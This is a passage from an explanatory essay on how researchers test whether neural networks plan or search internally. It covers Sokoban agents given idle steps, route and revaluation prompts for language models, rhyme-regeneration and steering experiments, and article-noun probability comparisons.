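These results are strong evidence against memorisation, because even without inner walls there are about 17 trillion ways to place a player, four boxes and four targets on separate squares of an 8-by-8 floor. But a network could learn many heuristics that work on any board, such as "don't push a box into a corner", from a modest number of levels.

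The third sign, which is more specific to search, is that performance improves with extra time. A search can use the time to examine more options, while a rule that goes straight from the board to a move gains nothing by waiting. Guez and colleagues made the network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that it processed the same board repeatedly. Its success rate on levels of medium difficulty rose by about 5%, while a simpler recurrent network didn't improve.

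In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a similar network and found that six idle steps improved its performance by 4.7%. The gain was larger on levels with longer solutions. The network solved some levels only with the extra steps. Without them, it put the first box on a target about four moves too early on those levels, which could block the rest of the solution.

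Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the network sometimes walked in circles without touching a box, even though every move carried a small penalty. Most of these circles began in the first five moves. If the network was circling to gain computing time, idle steps should work as a substitute. When the researchers made the network idle for six steps at the start of a level, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. In another test, they replaced each circle with the same number of idle steps. In at least 60% of levels, the network then followed its original route for at least 30 moves.

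All of this evidence comes from outside the network. It is strong evidence that the network does useful work while it waits, but that work could be either a search or the gradual improvement of a single plan. *Pacing outside the box*, an earlier post on this kind of network, called it a mesa-optimiser and described the benefit of extra time as "highly suggestive of planning". The benefit is better evidence of planning than of mesa-optimisation, because a mesa-optimiser has to search.

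### Checking the Sokoban test from inside

The Sokoban network is small enough that researchers could check the outside evidence against its activations. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict, for each square, which way a box would next move from it. The probe predicted box moves 50 steps in advance with over 90% accuracy. When they edited the activations to change a predicted direction, the box moved in the new direction in 49% of cases. Some of the failures came from edits that would have trapped a box. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any one of them worked, the success rate was 82%.

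The plan also became longer and more accurate during the idle steps, so the outside test had correctly indicated that the network was building a plan and using the extra time to improve it. This is good evidence of look-ahead, the first level of the standard.

Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating them and selecting the best. The network they studied sometimes dropped one plan for another, but they found no sign that it held several at once. They also trained a probe to find a value for each plan, without success. They concluded that the network probably doesn't search in this sense, but they marked the conclusion as low confidence because the network might evaluate plans in a way they hadn't thought to look for.

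Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same kind of network and described its method as closely resembling a search. Their probes showed several routes growing at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the network first represented a direct route that wouldn't work, then replaced it with a longer one that did. They took this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans.

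They also built levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the activations to steer the network toward the long route. For routes that the player walks, the edits worked in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on the layer. For routes where it pushes a box, they worked in 56% to 81%. Random edits of the same size worked in at most 34%.

Bush and colleagues examined copies of the network saved during the first 50 million steps of training. Copies with clearer representations of future moves gained more from idle steps, which makes it more likely that the benefit of extra time comes from the plan.

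The two papers, which share an author, agree that the network forms plans and acts on them, but disagree about whether it evaluates them. The evidence for evaluation is weaker. Bush and colleagues rely on examples of one route replacing another. A network could produce that sequence with a local rule that erases a route where it meets a wall and extends whatever remains, much as a language model's leading token can change between layers without any comparison. The steering experiments show that the chosen plan matters, but not how the network chose it. Settling the question would require finding the network's assessment of a route and changing it without changing the route.

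Researchers with full access to a network of about 1.3 million parameters still couldn't settle whether it searches. The network performed better when given idle steps, which correctly indicated that it builds a plan over time. The remaining explanation that doesn't involve search is that it keeps revising one plan.

### Why a forward pass has no time dial

An ordinary transformer can't take idle steps, because nothing carries over when it runs the same prompt again. A tester can add filler words to the prompt, but these, like blank tokens, add only working space, not serial steps. If accuracy rises with filler, the model has used the space for something. If accuracy doesn't rise, the model might still be running a search that needs more layers rather than more space.

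Written reasoning and higher effort settings add serial steps, but any search they allow may happen in the written text rather than inside the model. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 48-layer one doesn't isolate the effect of time either, since the two have different weights and usually different training.

In looped models such as Huginn, we can vary the computation per token by changing the number of loops. As in Sokoban, better results with more loops wouldn't prove that the model searches, because extra loops could also help a model that never compares candidate answers.

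### Matching errors to the size of a search

Instead of giving a model more time, a tester can give it harder problems and see whether its errors follow the amount of search each problem needs. If every step offers b choices and the answer depends on looking d steps ahead, an exhaustive search has to examine this many lines:

lines = bᵈ

Suppose a model can examine at most 1,000 sequences of choices. With two choices per step, it can look nine steps ahead, because 2⁹ is 512 and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. With ten choices per step, it can look only three steps ahead. Its accuracy should therefore drop at the tenth step when there are two choices and at the fourth when there are ten. We wouldn't expect a heuristic that responds to surface features of the problem to fail at exactly those points.

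The tester also has to specify which kind of search a difficulty test is for, because different kinds produce different patterns of error. With the reachable-set method that Saparov and colleagues found, for example, the limit depends on the length of the path rather than the number of branches. A tester who expected errors to follow bᵈ would wrongly conclude that such a network wasn't searching.

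Taufeeque and colleagues ran a test of this kind in Sokoban. They compared the number of idle steps each level needed with the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm that extends the most promising partial solution first. They found no correlation, but levels that needed more idle steps tended to have longer solutions. This fits a network that extends one plan until it is complete, since that work depends on the plan's length rather than on the number of alternatives. It is evidence against a search like A*, though a search with better guesses about where to look could examine quite different positions.

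In *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023) report some early data on language models. They described small networks of connected rooms, people or objects to several models and asked for routes through them. The table gives average scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Steps to the goal | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
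| 1 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Any number, up to the longest shortest path | 0.47 | 0.31 |

A limited search would produce this decline, but so would simply following links. A model that follows each link correctly 90% of the time completes one step in 90% of cases, two in 81% and three in 73%, even when there is only one way to go. GPT-4's scores fall faster than that, but they average over networks of very different shapes. Size also wasn't the only thing that made a network hard. Models often did worse on a 15-point network with three dense clusters than on a 16-point network with four clusters and more paths between them.

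To separate these explanations, a tester could vary only the number of wrong branches leading out from the start, keeping the prompt and the correct path the same length. Problems with fewer wrong branches could include extra links between points that can't be reached from the start, so that every prompt has the same number of links. If accuracy still fell as wrong branches were added, simple link-following would be a poor explanation. But a heuristic might also get worse, because a wrong branch from the start resembles the right one more closely than a disconnected link does. This kind of distraction is the hardest non-search explanation to rule out in difficulty tests.

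### Picking a maximum without writing

A small experiment from the time of GPT-4-turbo varied where a model could do its work instead of how much work the problem needed. Each option was a position and a list of digits, for example:

- A: position 2 in [3, 2, 1]
- B: position 0 in [2, 1, 3]
- C: position 1 in [2, 3, 1]

Counting starts from 0, so A has the value 1, B has 2 and C has 3. The model had to name the option with the highest value.

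In one version, the model could explain its working before it answered. In the others, it had to answer immediately with a single letter, and the instructions came either before or after the options. The order matters because the model can't attend to later text. If the instructions come first, it can work out each option's value as it reads that option, then compare the results. If they come last, it must look back at all the options and work out their values within a few positions at the end of the prompt.

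| Condition | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Written working | Best condition | Best condition |
| Letter only, instructions first | Failed | Partly succeeded |
| Letter only, instructions last | Failed | Failed |

The experimenter also explained the last row structurally, saying a transformer can't reuse one evaluation circuit for several candidates within a single position.

The failure with instructions last may have little to do with comparing options, though. The experimenter also showed each model a single option and asked only for its value. With the instructions last, GPT-4-turbo did nearly as badly on this as on the full task. A model that can't look up one digit in time can't compare three by any method. A commenter similarly found that putting instructions first helped GPT-3.5-turbo apply a rule several times in a row. That task has no candidates to compare, so the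 effect of order isn't specific to search.

GPT-4-turbo's partial success is also ambiguous. The three options above have the values 1, 2 and 3, as do those in the experiment's other printed examples. If no two options ever share a value, every three-option question must use these values, and the correct option is always the one that points to a 3. A model could check each option for a 3 without comparing values. The same shortcut works for longer lists. A better version of the experiment would vary the highest value, so that 4 is the winning value in one question and a losing value in another.

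Both models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about what current models can do in a single pass. The design is still useful because it tests the model both with and without a separate place in the text for each candidate. Someone repeating it should first choose a value that the model can reliably compute for a single option when the instructions come last. If the model could evaluate every option separately but still failed to pick the best, the difficulty would lie in comparing them.

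### Changing rewards and routes

Psychologists have long tested for planning by changing the goal. In the experiments that led to the idea of a cognitive map, Edward Tolman let rats explore a maze that contained no reward. When he later added one, they quickly found the shortest route to it, so they had evidently learned the layout of the maze as well as which turns had paid off.

Modern versions of the test change one thing after learning. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version in which people first see two sequences of three images, each followed by a different reward. Then they see only the later part of each sequence, with either the rewards swapped (reward revaluation) or the third images swapped (transition revaluation). Finally, they choose between the two starting images, which they haven't seen since the change.

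Someone who had stored only a value for each starting image would keep choosing the old favourite, while someone who worked out where each image now leads would switch. Researchers therefore traditionally took switching as a sign that people used a model of the task to predict the consequences of their choice.

Momennejad and colleagues turned this into text. In their simplest prompt, room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, which has a chest with $10. Room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, which has a chest with $50. The reader starts in a lobby and should choose room 2. In one follow-up, the chest in room 5 now holds $100. In another, room 3 now leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. Either change makes room 1 the right choice.

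### Passing without a search

A learner can pass the reward test without looking ahead when it chooses. Its method is to store, for each starting point, how often it can expect to visit every later place. This is the successor representation. If M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ after starting at s, with later visits usually counting for less, and R(s′) is the reward there, then the value of starting at s is:

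V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

If we ignore the discount for later visits, the learner in the rooms example has stored that room 1 leads to one visit to room 5 and none to room 6, so it values room 1 at 1 × $10 + 0 × $50 = $10. When the chest in room 5 turns out to hold $100, the same calculation gives 1 × $100 + 0 × $50 = $100. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that this method can adapt to new rewards without planning or simulating future steps.

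Changed routes are harder because the learner discovers the new exits after being dropped into rooms 3 and 4, so what it stored about rooms 1 and 2 is out of date. The table compares the values of rooms 1 and 2 under each method.

| Situation | Correct values | Stored values | Stored visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $10, $50 | $10, $50 | $10, $50 |
| Room 5 holds $100 | $100, $50 | $10, $50 | $100, $50 |
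| Rooms 3 and 4 swap exits | $50, $10 | $10, $50 | $10, $50 |

Transition revaluation is therefore the stronger test. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* uses the successor representation to explain how simpler learning can produce choices that seem to come from a model of the task. According to *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, experiments have found that when the routes change, people have some of the difficulty that the successor representation predicts.

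A system that searches can also fail these tests if the model it searches is out of date. Momennejad and colleagues note that, in earlier research, several reinforcement-learning systems that plan with learned models failed reward-revaluation tests. One of them was MuZero, which uses Monte Carlo tree search to choose its moves.

### Revaluation prompts for language models

The table shows how three of the language models did on these prompts, averaged over rooms, people and objects and over networks of several shapes.

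| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original choice | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| Changed reward | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Changed route | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Changed reward that requires a new policy | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The models did about as well after a simple change as before it, and changed routes weren't clearly harder than changed rewards. The successor representation predicts a different pattern. But the scores were low to begin with and varied a lot between prompts. Guessing between rooms 1 and 2 also gives the right answer half the time.

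A model could also pass both follow-ups described above simply by switching its answer whenever it reads about a change, because the right answer moves from room 2 to room 1 in each. Adding changes that leave the best room the same, such as raising the value of the chest in room 5 from $10 to $20, would catch this.

Momennejad and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the prompts for small networks spell out every route, so after a change a model only has to alter one step of a route it was given. For larger networks, the prompts gave only the direct connections, and models performed much worse. GPT-4 could list the connections correctly, but it failed all 30 attempts to find the shortest path into a neighbouring cluster when it always chose the most probable token. With more random sampling, it succeeded at most 10% of the time. Models invented connections, took long detours or went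 in loops.

They concluded that these models had no planning ability of their own. The failures are good evidence that the models of 2023 had no reliable general method for finding paths, at least when they answered without much written reasoning. The failures are weaker evidence about internal search in general, since a model could search well in areas where training rewarded search and badly in unfamiliar puzzles.

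Letting the model reason first sometimes made a large difference. One test added a door in the lobby that opened a shortcut to the best chest. GPT-4 scored 0.56 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.52, but both scored 1.00 when the prompt also encouraged step-by-step reasoning. In a version with a teleportation portal, this encouragement didn't help GPT-4, which scored 0.54 without it and 0.50 with it. A gain from written reasoning isn't evidence that the model searches internally.

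These prompts also differ from the experiments with people, who learn the routes first and have to update that knowledge later. A language model has the original routes and the change in the same prompt, so it can combine them when it reaches the question. To study how models do this, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, gave 11 open models, with up to about 70 billion parameters, short statements such as "Alice has daughter Beth" and "Beth has daughter Carol", then asked about relationships not stated in the text. Most of the larger models could work out that Alice is Carol's grandmother, and could do the same with made-up names.

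Qin and colleagues then replaced the activations for "Beth" with those for "Eve" from a similar prompt about another family. The model behaved as if Eve were Alice's daughter and Carol's mother. From this and related experiments, they concluded that models mostly store each stated relationship as a separate link and join the links when a question requires it.

They didn't test revaluation, but their result suggests how a model could pass such a test. A model that joins links only when it reaches the question has no outdated summary to correct, so if the prompt replaces one link, it can use the new one. It could follow both routes from the lobby and compare the rewards at the end, which would be a small search between two candidates supplied by the prompt. Or it could start from the largest reward and follow the links back to the lobby, without evaluating the other room. Both methods would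 pass every reward and route change described here.

The tests would be harder to pass this way if the model had learned the routes in training and the prompt mentioned only the change. A tester could fine-tune a model on texts about an invented building, then tell it that one door now leads somewhere else and ask for a one-word answer. A stored summary of where each room leads would give the old answer. A correct answer would show that the model can combine old knowledge with new, but the model could have done so by following one chain of links.

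## Testing for look-ahead from the generated text and its probabilities

The wording of a text can also contain evidence of look-ahead. If a model chose a later word in advance and wrote towards it, the earlier words should fit that word better than chance. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's carrot couplet, for example, someone who saw only "His hunger was like a starving" could guess the rhyme more accurately than chance. Measuring this doesn't require access to the model's activations.

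### Finishing a line without its rhyme

In *What's the plan?*, Maar and colleagues used this idea to test 23 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Claude wrote the first lines of the couplets, 20 for each of ten rhymes, such as *-ing* or *-ight*. Each model completed each first line 50 times, producing 1,000 couplets per rhyme.

Given the first line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". In a test the researchers call regeneration, they delete the first line and the word "sing", then have the model continue from "Soaring above where true joy will". The prompt no longer contains "wing", so if the model still writes "sing", "bring" or another *-ing* rhyme, the words before it must have made that ending likely.

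Some endings will match by chance. The chance rate is estimated by averaging the shares of regenerated words that belong to each of the other nine rhyme groups. As an invented example, suppose 12% of the words regenerated for *-ing* lines rhyme with "wing" and 18% belong to the other nine groups combined. The average for those groups is 2%, so the *-ing* rhyme appears six times as often as expected by chance.

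This comparison could mislead for a single rhyme. If *-ight* words end 10% of all lines and *-oat* words end 1%, regardless of the first line, then *-ight* lines will seem to show planning. But *-oat* lines will fall short by the same amount, so averaging over all the rhymes cancels the error. The researchers also included second lines that failed to rhyme. Keeping only the lines that rhymed would have selected text that happened to lead to a rhyme, even from a model that never prepared for one.

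Every model scored above chance, though the paper shows the rates only in charts, without exact figures. Larger models and instruction-tuned models generally did better. The researchers concluded that all the models they tested plan implicitly.

The results are good evidence that the first line influences the words leading up to the rhyme, but the influence may begin only a word or two before the end. For example, "golden" is enough to make "light" a likely next word. Hanna and Ameisen found that even large models rarely plan far ahead, and a regeneration rate above chance is compatible with that finding.

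A tester could measure the look-ahead distance by deleting more of the line. If the model received only "Soaring above" and finished the line with an *-ing* ending unusually often, that would show that the first two words already favoured the rhyme.

### Topic, style and habit

A line about a bird might end in "sing" because of its topic, even in a poem that doesn't rhyme. The chance baseline doesn't rule out this explanation, because first lines with different rhymes probably also differ in topic. It does account for general poetic style, since a tendency to end lines with "night" would raise the rate of *-ight* words after every first line.

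Maar and colleagues checked whether the results depended on how the models split words into tokens. If all the words in a rhyme group ended with the same token, the test might detect a preference for that token rather than a sound. But 51% to 72% of the rhyming words were single tokens, depending on the model family, and the results changed little when the researchers used only first lines whose last word was a single token in every model.

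To control for topic, the researchers could have used pairs of first lines that differed only in their rhyme. For example, "At dawn the captain climbed aboard his boat" could also end in "ship". Each model would write second lines for both versions, and the researchers would delete the endings as before. If the model restored *-oat* words more often in the lines it had written after "boat" than in those it had written after "ship", topic would be a poor explanation. They could also have asked for unrhymed second lines and measured how often those led to the same words.

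Even these controls wouldn't rule out a learned habit. *Anticipation in LLMs*, a post from the time of GPT-4, discusses a poem about an angry turtle in which GPT-3 rhymed "true" with "you" in the last line, "If you take the time, he'll be friends with you". Most words that rhyme with "true", such as "stew" and "queue", wouldn't fit naturally after "with", so the model seems to have prepared for "you". The last line also addresses the reader from its start, though the rest of the poem doesn't.

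The post offers another explanation, that a model could learn to write the words that usually come before a rhyme without representing the rhyme itself. In poems, a line that follows one ending in "true" often ends in "you", so it also tends to contain words that come before "you". Suppose someone deleted the second word of every rhyming pair from a model's training poems. The model would never see "you" as the rhyme for "true", but it could still learn to write "friends with" near the end of the next line. Another language model would then probably complete the line with "you", and the couplet would seem planned.

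The post's author saw a sign of this in the rhymes. "Shell" is an obvious word for a poem about a turtle, but its rhyme, "tell", shifts the subject from the turtle's anger to its inability to explain that anger. If a model chose both words together, the second should fit the poem about as well as the first. In the GPT-3 and GPT-4 poems the author examined, the second word usually fitted worse. This counts against the models choosing rhymes in pairs, but they could still choose the second word at the start of the line it ends and write that line to lead up to it.

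*Axes of planning in LLMs partial lit review* makes a similar distinction between inferring the next words from earlier text and reasoning back from a future goal. The regeneration test can't tell the two apart, because both make the later word more likely. Unfamiliar rhymes would make habit a weaker explanation. If the first line introduced a creature called a "zorn", the model couldn't have learned what usually comes next in poems about zorns, though it could still rely on habits learned from words that sound similar.

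A model may sometimes anticipate several tokens only because they form one unit of meaning. After "Benjamin", a model writing about the inventor may already represent "Franklin" because it treats the name as a whole. This could count as look-ahead, but it is little evidence of whether the model can prepare for the end of a sentence.

### Early words that lead to a dead end

Generated text can also provide evidence against look-ahead, when an early word makes a good ending impossible. *Anticipation in LLMs* describes two tasks where this can happen.

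In one, GPT-4 had to combine three functions to turn 4 into 50:

f(y) = y²

g(y) = y + 2

h(y) = 3y

The right answer is g(h(f(4))), since 4² is 16, 3 × 16 is 48, and 48 + 2 is 50. GPT-4 wrote f(g(h(x))), which gives 196 when x is 4, and it calculated that value correctly when asked. Its answer was wrong from the first letter, because an expression that starts with f applies the squaring last, and 50 isn't a perfect square.

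The other task was to put scrambled words in order. Given "broke he saw the", GPT-4 wrote "he saw the broke" instead of "he broke the saw". "He saw" is a natural way to begin a sentence, but it uses "saw" as the verb and leaves no noun to follow "the".

These failures suggest that GPT-4 chose its first words without checking where they led. According to the post, GPT-4 could find the right combination of functions if it first tried several in writing, which is external search. But GPT-4 might still have looked ahead in more familiar tasks, and the examples come from a model several generations old. Success on the function task also wouldn't have proved that a model compared the six possible orders, since it could work backwards from 50 by subtracting 2, dividing by 3 and taking the square root.

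### Steering the rhyme

*What's the plan?* also reports steering experiments, which test whether information about the rhyme causes the earlier words to change. Unlike regeneration, steering requires access to activations. The researchers averaged each model's activations over up to 85 first lines for each rhyme. To change the rhyme from *-ing* to *-ight*, they added this vector to the residual stream at one layer and one token:

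steering vector = 1.5 × (average for *-ight* lines − average for *-ing* lines)

After steering, Gemma2 9B followed the line about the bird's wing with "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were already the weakest at rhyming.

The researchers then applied the regeneration test to the steered lines. With the first line removed, the models restored the new rhyme about as often as they had restored the original rhyme in unsteered lines. Steering had therefore changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

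This partly answers the objection about topic, because the first line stayed the same. But the steering vector came from whole first lines, and lines that end in "night" or "light" probably share subjects, so adding the vector might have changed the topic as well as the rhyme. A vector made from matched pairs of first lines, such as those about the boat and the ship, would separate rhyme from topic better.

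The models may also have prepared for a sound but not a particular word. The researchers tried to steer the models between "night" and "light", but changed the frequency of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Steering towards a whole rhyme group worked better. The researchers suggest that choosing a specific word in advance may emerge in larger models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

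In Gemma2 9B, much of steering's effect depended on two attention heads. Giving these heads the outputs they would have had under steering, while leaving the rest of the model unsteered, reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the scores of the competing next tokens in four couplets. Throughout the second line, the heads attend to the last word of the first line and to the line break, but they usually affect the output only towards the end of the second line, which again fits preparation over a short distance.

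Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, but steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The result for Gemma3 27B agrees with the patching experiments in *Where's the Plan?*. Gemma3 27B could still plan well when later tokens were blocked from attending to either position alone, but it could not complete the task well when both were blocked.

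### Steering an answer

The researchers also tested whether steering towards a noun would change the article before it. They paired nouns such as *elephant* and *whale*, then wrote questions that suggested one or the other. When they steered a model from *elephant* towards *whale*, it used *an* less often and *a* more often. All 23 models showed this pattern, although steering often failed to produce the new noun when the question strongly suggested the old one.

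A smaller experiment used Gemma3 27B and questions like "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" The answer began "Now there", so the model had to choose "is" or "are" before giving the number. The table shows how often steering produced the new verb and the new number.

| Correct answer | Steered towards | New verb | New number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 52.8% | 0.0% |
| 3 | 1 | 9.4% | 9.0% |

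On the question about the keys, steering produced "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt instead, the model never wrote "1", so the change of verb can't explain the change of number. They take this as a sign that the vector sometimes captures a planned answer, which the model uses to choose the verb. But the evidence is thin. Each answer had ten test questions, so the one about the keys could account for nearly all of the 9.4%. In the other direction, steering changed the verb about half the time without ever producing the new number, which suggests the vector acted on the verb directly.

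### Comparing article and noun probabilities

A tester could also use the choice between *a* and *an* to check for look-ahead from output probabilities alone. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the tester wants to know how a model chooses the article after "She handles financial records, so she is".

The tester first measures how likely the model is to name each profession, using a separate question whose answer doesn't include an article. The prompts in *What's the plan?* could be adapted for this. They begin with two sample questions, answered "a bicycle" and "an airplane". If those answers were changed to "bicycle" and "airplane", the model would probably answer the next question without an article too. If a noun takes several tokens, the tester multiplies the tokens' probabilities.

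Suppose the model gives *bookkeeper* a probability of 0.4, *accountant* 0.35 and *auditor* 0.25. The last two need *an* before them, so the implied probability of *an* is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.6.

Next, the tester reads the model's article probabilities after the original sentence. Some of the probability will go to other words, such as *responsible*, so the tester calculates the share that *an* has of the two articles:

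share of *an* = p(an) / (p(an) + p(a))

If the model assigns probability 0.42 to *an* and 0.28 to *a*, the share for *an* is 0.42 / 0.70 = 0.6, which matches the implied probability. The table shows the share that each way of choosing the article would produce for three sets of noun probabilities, assuming that *an* makes up 20% of all uses of the two articles.

| bookkeeper, accountant, auditor | Weigh all three nouns | Commit to the likeliest noun | Ignore the noun |
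|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| 0.8, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.20 |

A match with the implied probability suggests that the model weighs the alternatives. A share close to 0 or 1 suggests that it has committed to one noun, and a share close to the general frequency suggests no look-ahead. The tester has to choose prompts for which these predictions differ. When *bookkeeper* has a probability of 0.8, for example, weighing the nouns and ignoring them lead to the same share. One match could be a coincidence, so the tester would need many prompts, with implied probabilities ranging from near 0 to near 1.

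The two prompts must also produce similar nouns. A model might prefer *accountant* as a bare answer but write "a bookkeeper" in a sentence. It might also put an adjective after the article, as in "a certified accountant", so that the adjective determines the article. These differences could hide look-ahead or make a model that weighs several nouns appear to commit to one. The test also works only if the model is unsure about the noun. If the separate question gives *accountant* a probability of 0.99, weighing several nouns and committing to one lead to almost the same article probabilities.

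### Why sampled continuations can't replace the noun question

If a company doesn't reveal its model's probabilities, a tester can estimate the probabilities of the two articles by sampling the next token repeatedly. With 1,000 samples in which the model chose one of the two articles, the estimated share for each would usually be within about 0.03 of its true share.

Sampling whole continuations of "She handles financial records, so she is" and counting the nouns can't test the article probabilities, because the model writes each noun after it has already chosen the article. Suppose a model chooses the article without considering the noun that will follow, and writes *an* 20% of the time. After *an*, it always writes *accountant* or *auditor*, and after *a*, it always writes *bookkeeper*. In 1,000 continuations, about 200 will have a noun that needs *an*. The tester would calculate an implied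 probability of about 0.2, which matches the model's probability of *an* even though the model didn't look ahead.

The match is guaranteed for any model that follows each article with a suitable noun:

p(noun that needs *an*) = p(an) × 1 + p(a) × 0 = p(an)

The article came first and limited which nouns could follow, so the nouns can't show whether the model considered them before writing the article. The separate question avoids this problem because the model names a profession without first writing one.

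### What a match leaves open

A match could still come from a learned link between financial records and *an*.

Invented nouns would make this explanation less plausible. The prompt could say that an island has two kinds of record keeper, orvids and tambers, and that six in ten are orvids. After "Mara keeps records on the island, so she is", the share of *an* should be about 0.6. Swapping the two names should lower it to about 0.4. A model couldn't make that change using only a learned link between financial records and *an*, so this result would be good evidence that possible later nouns influence the article.

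Passing the test still wouldn't show that the model evaluated the nouns and chose between them. It could have computed the article probabilities as a weighted average to which *orvid* and *tamber* both contribute, without rejecting either.

Near-certainty about the article would fit better with the model having chosen a noun, since that noun would have determined the article almost alone. But the model could have chosen the noun because the prompt activated it most strongly, without comparing it with any alternatives, as may have happened with "rabbit".

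A model could also search for a few likely nouns and weigh only those, as beam search keeps only a few likely continuations. Discarding a noun with a probability of 0.01 would change the probability of *an* by about 0.01 at most. That is smaller than the likely error from measuring the nouns' probabilities with a different prompt, so the test couldn't distinguish this search from an average over all the nouns.
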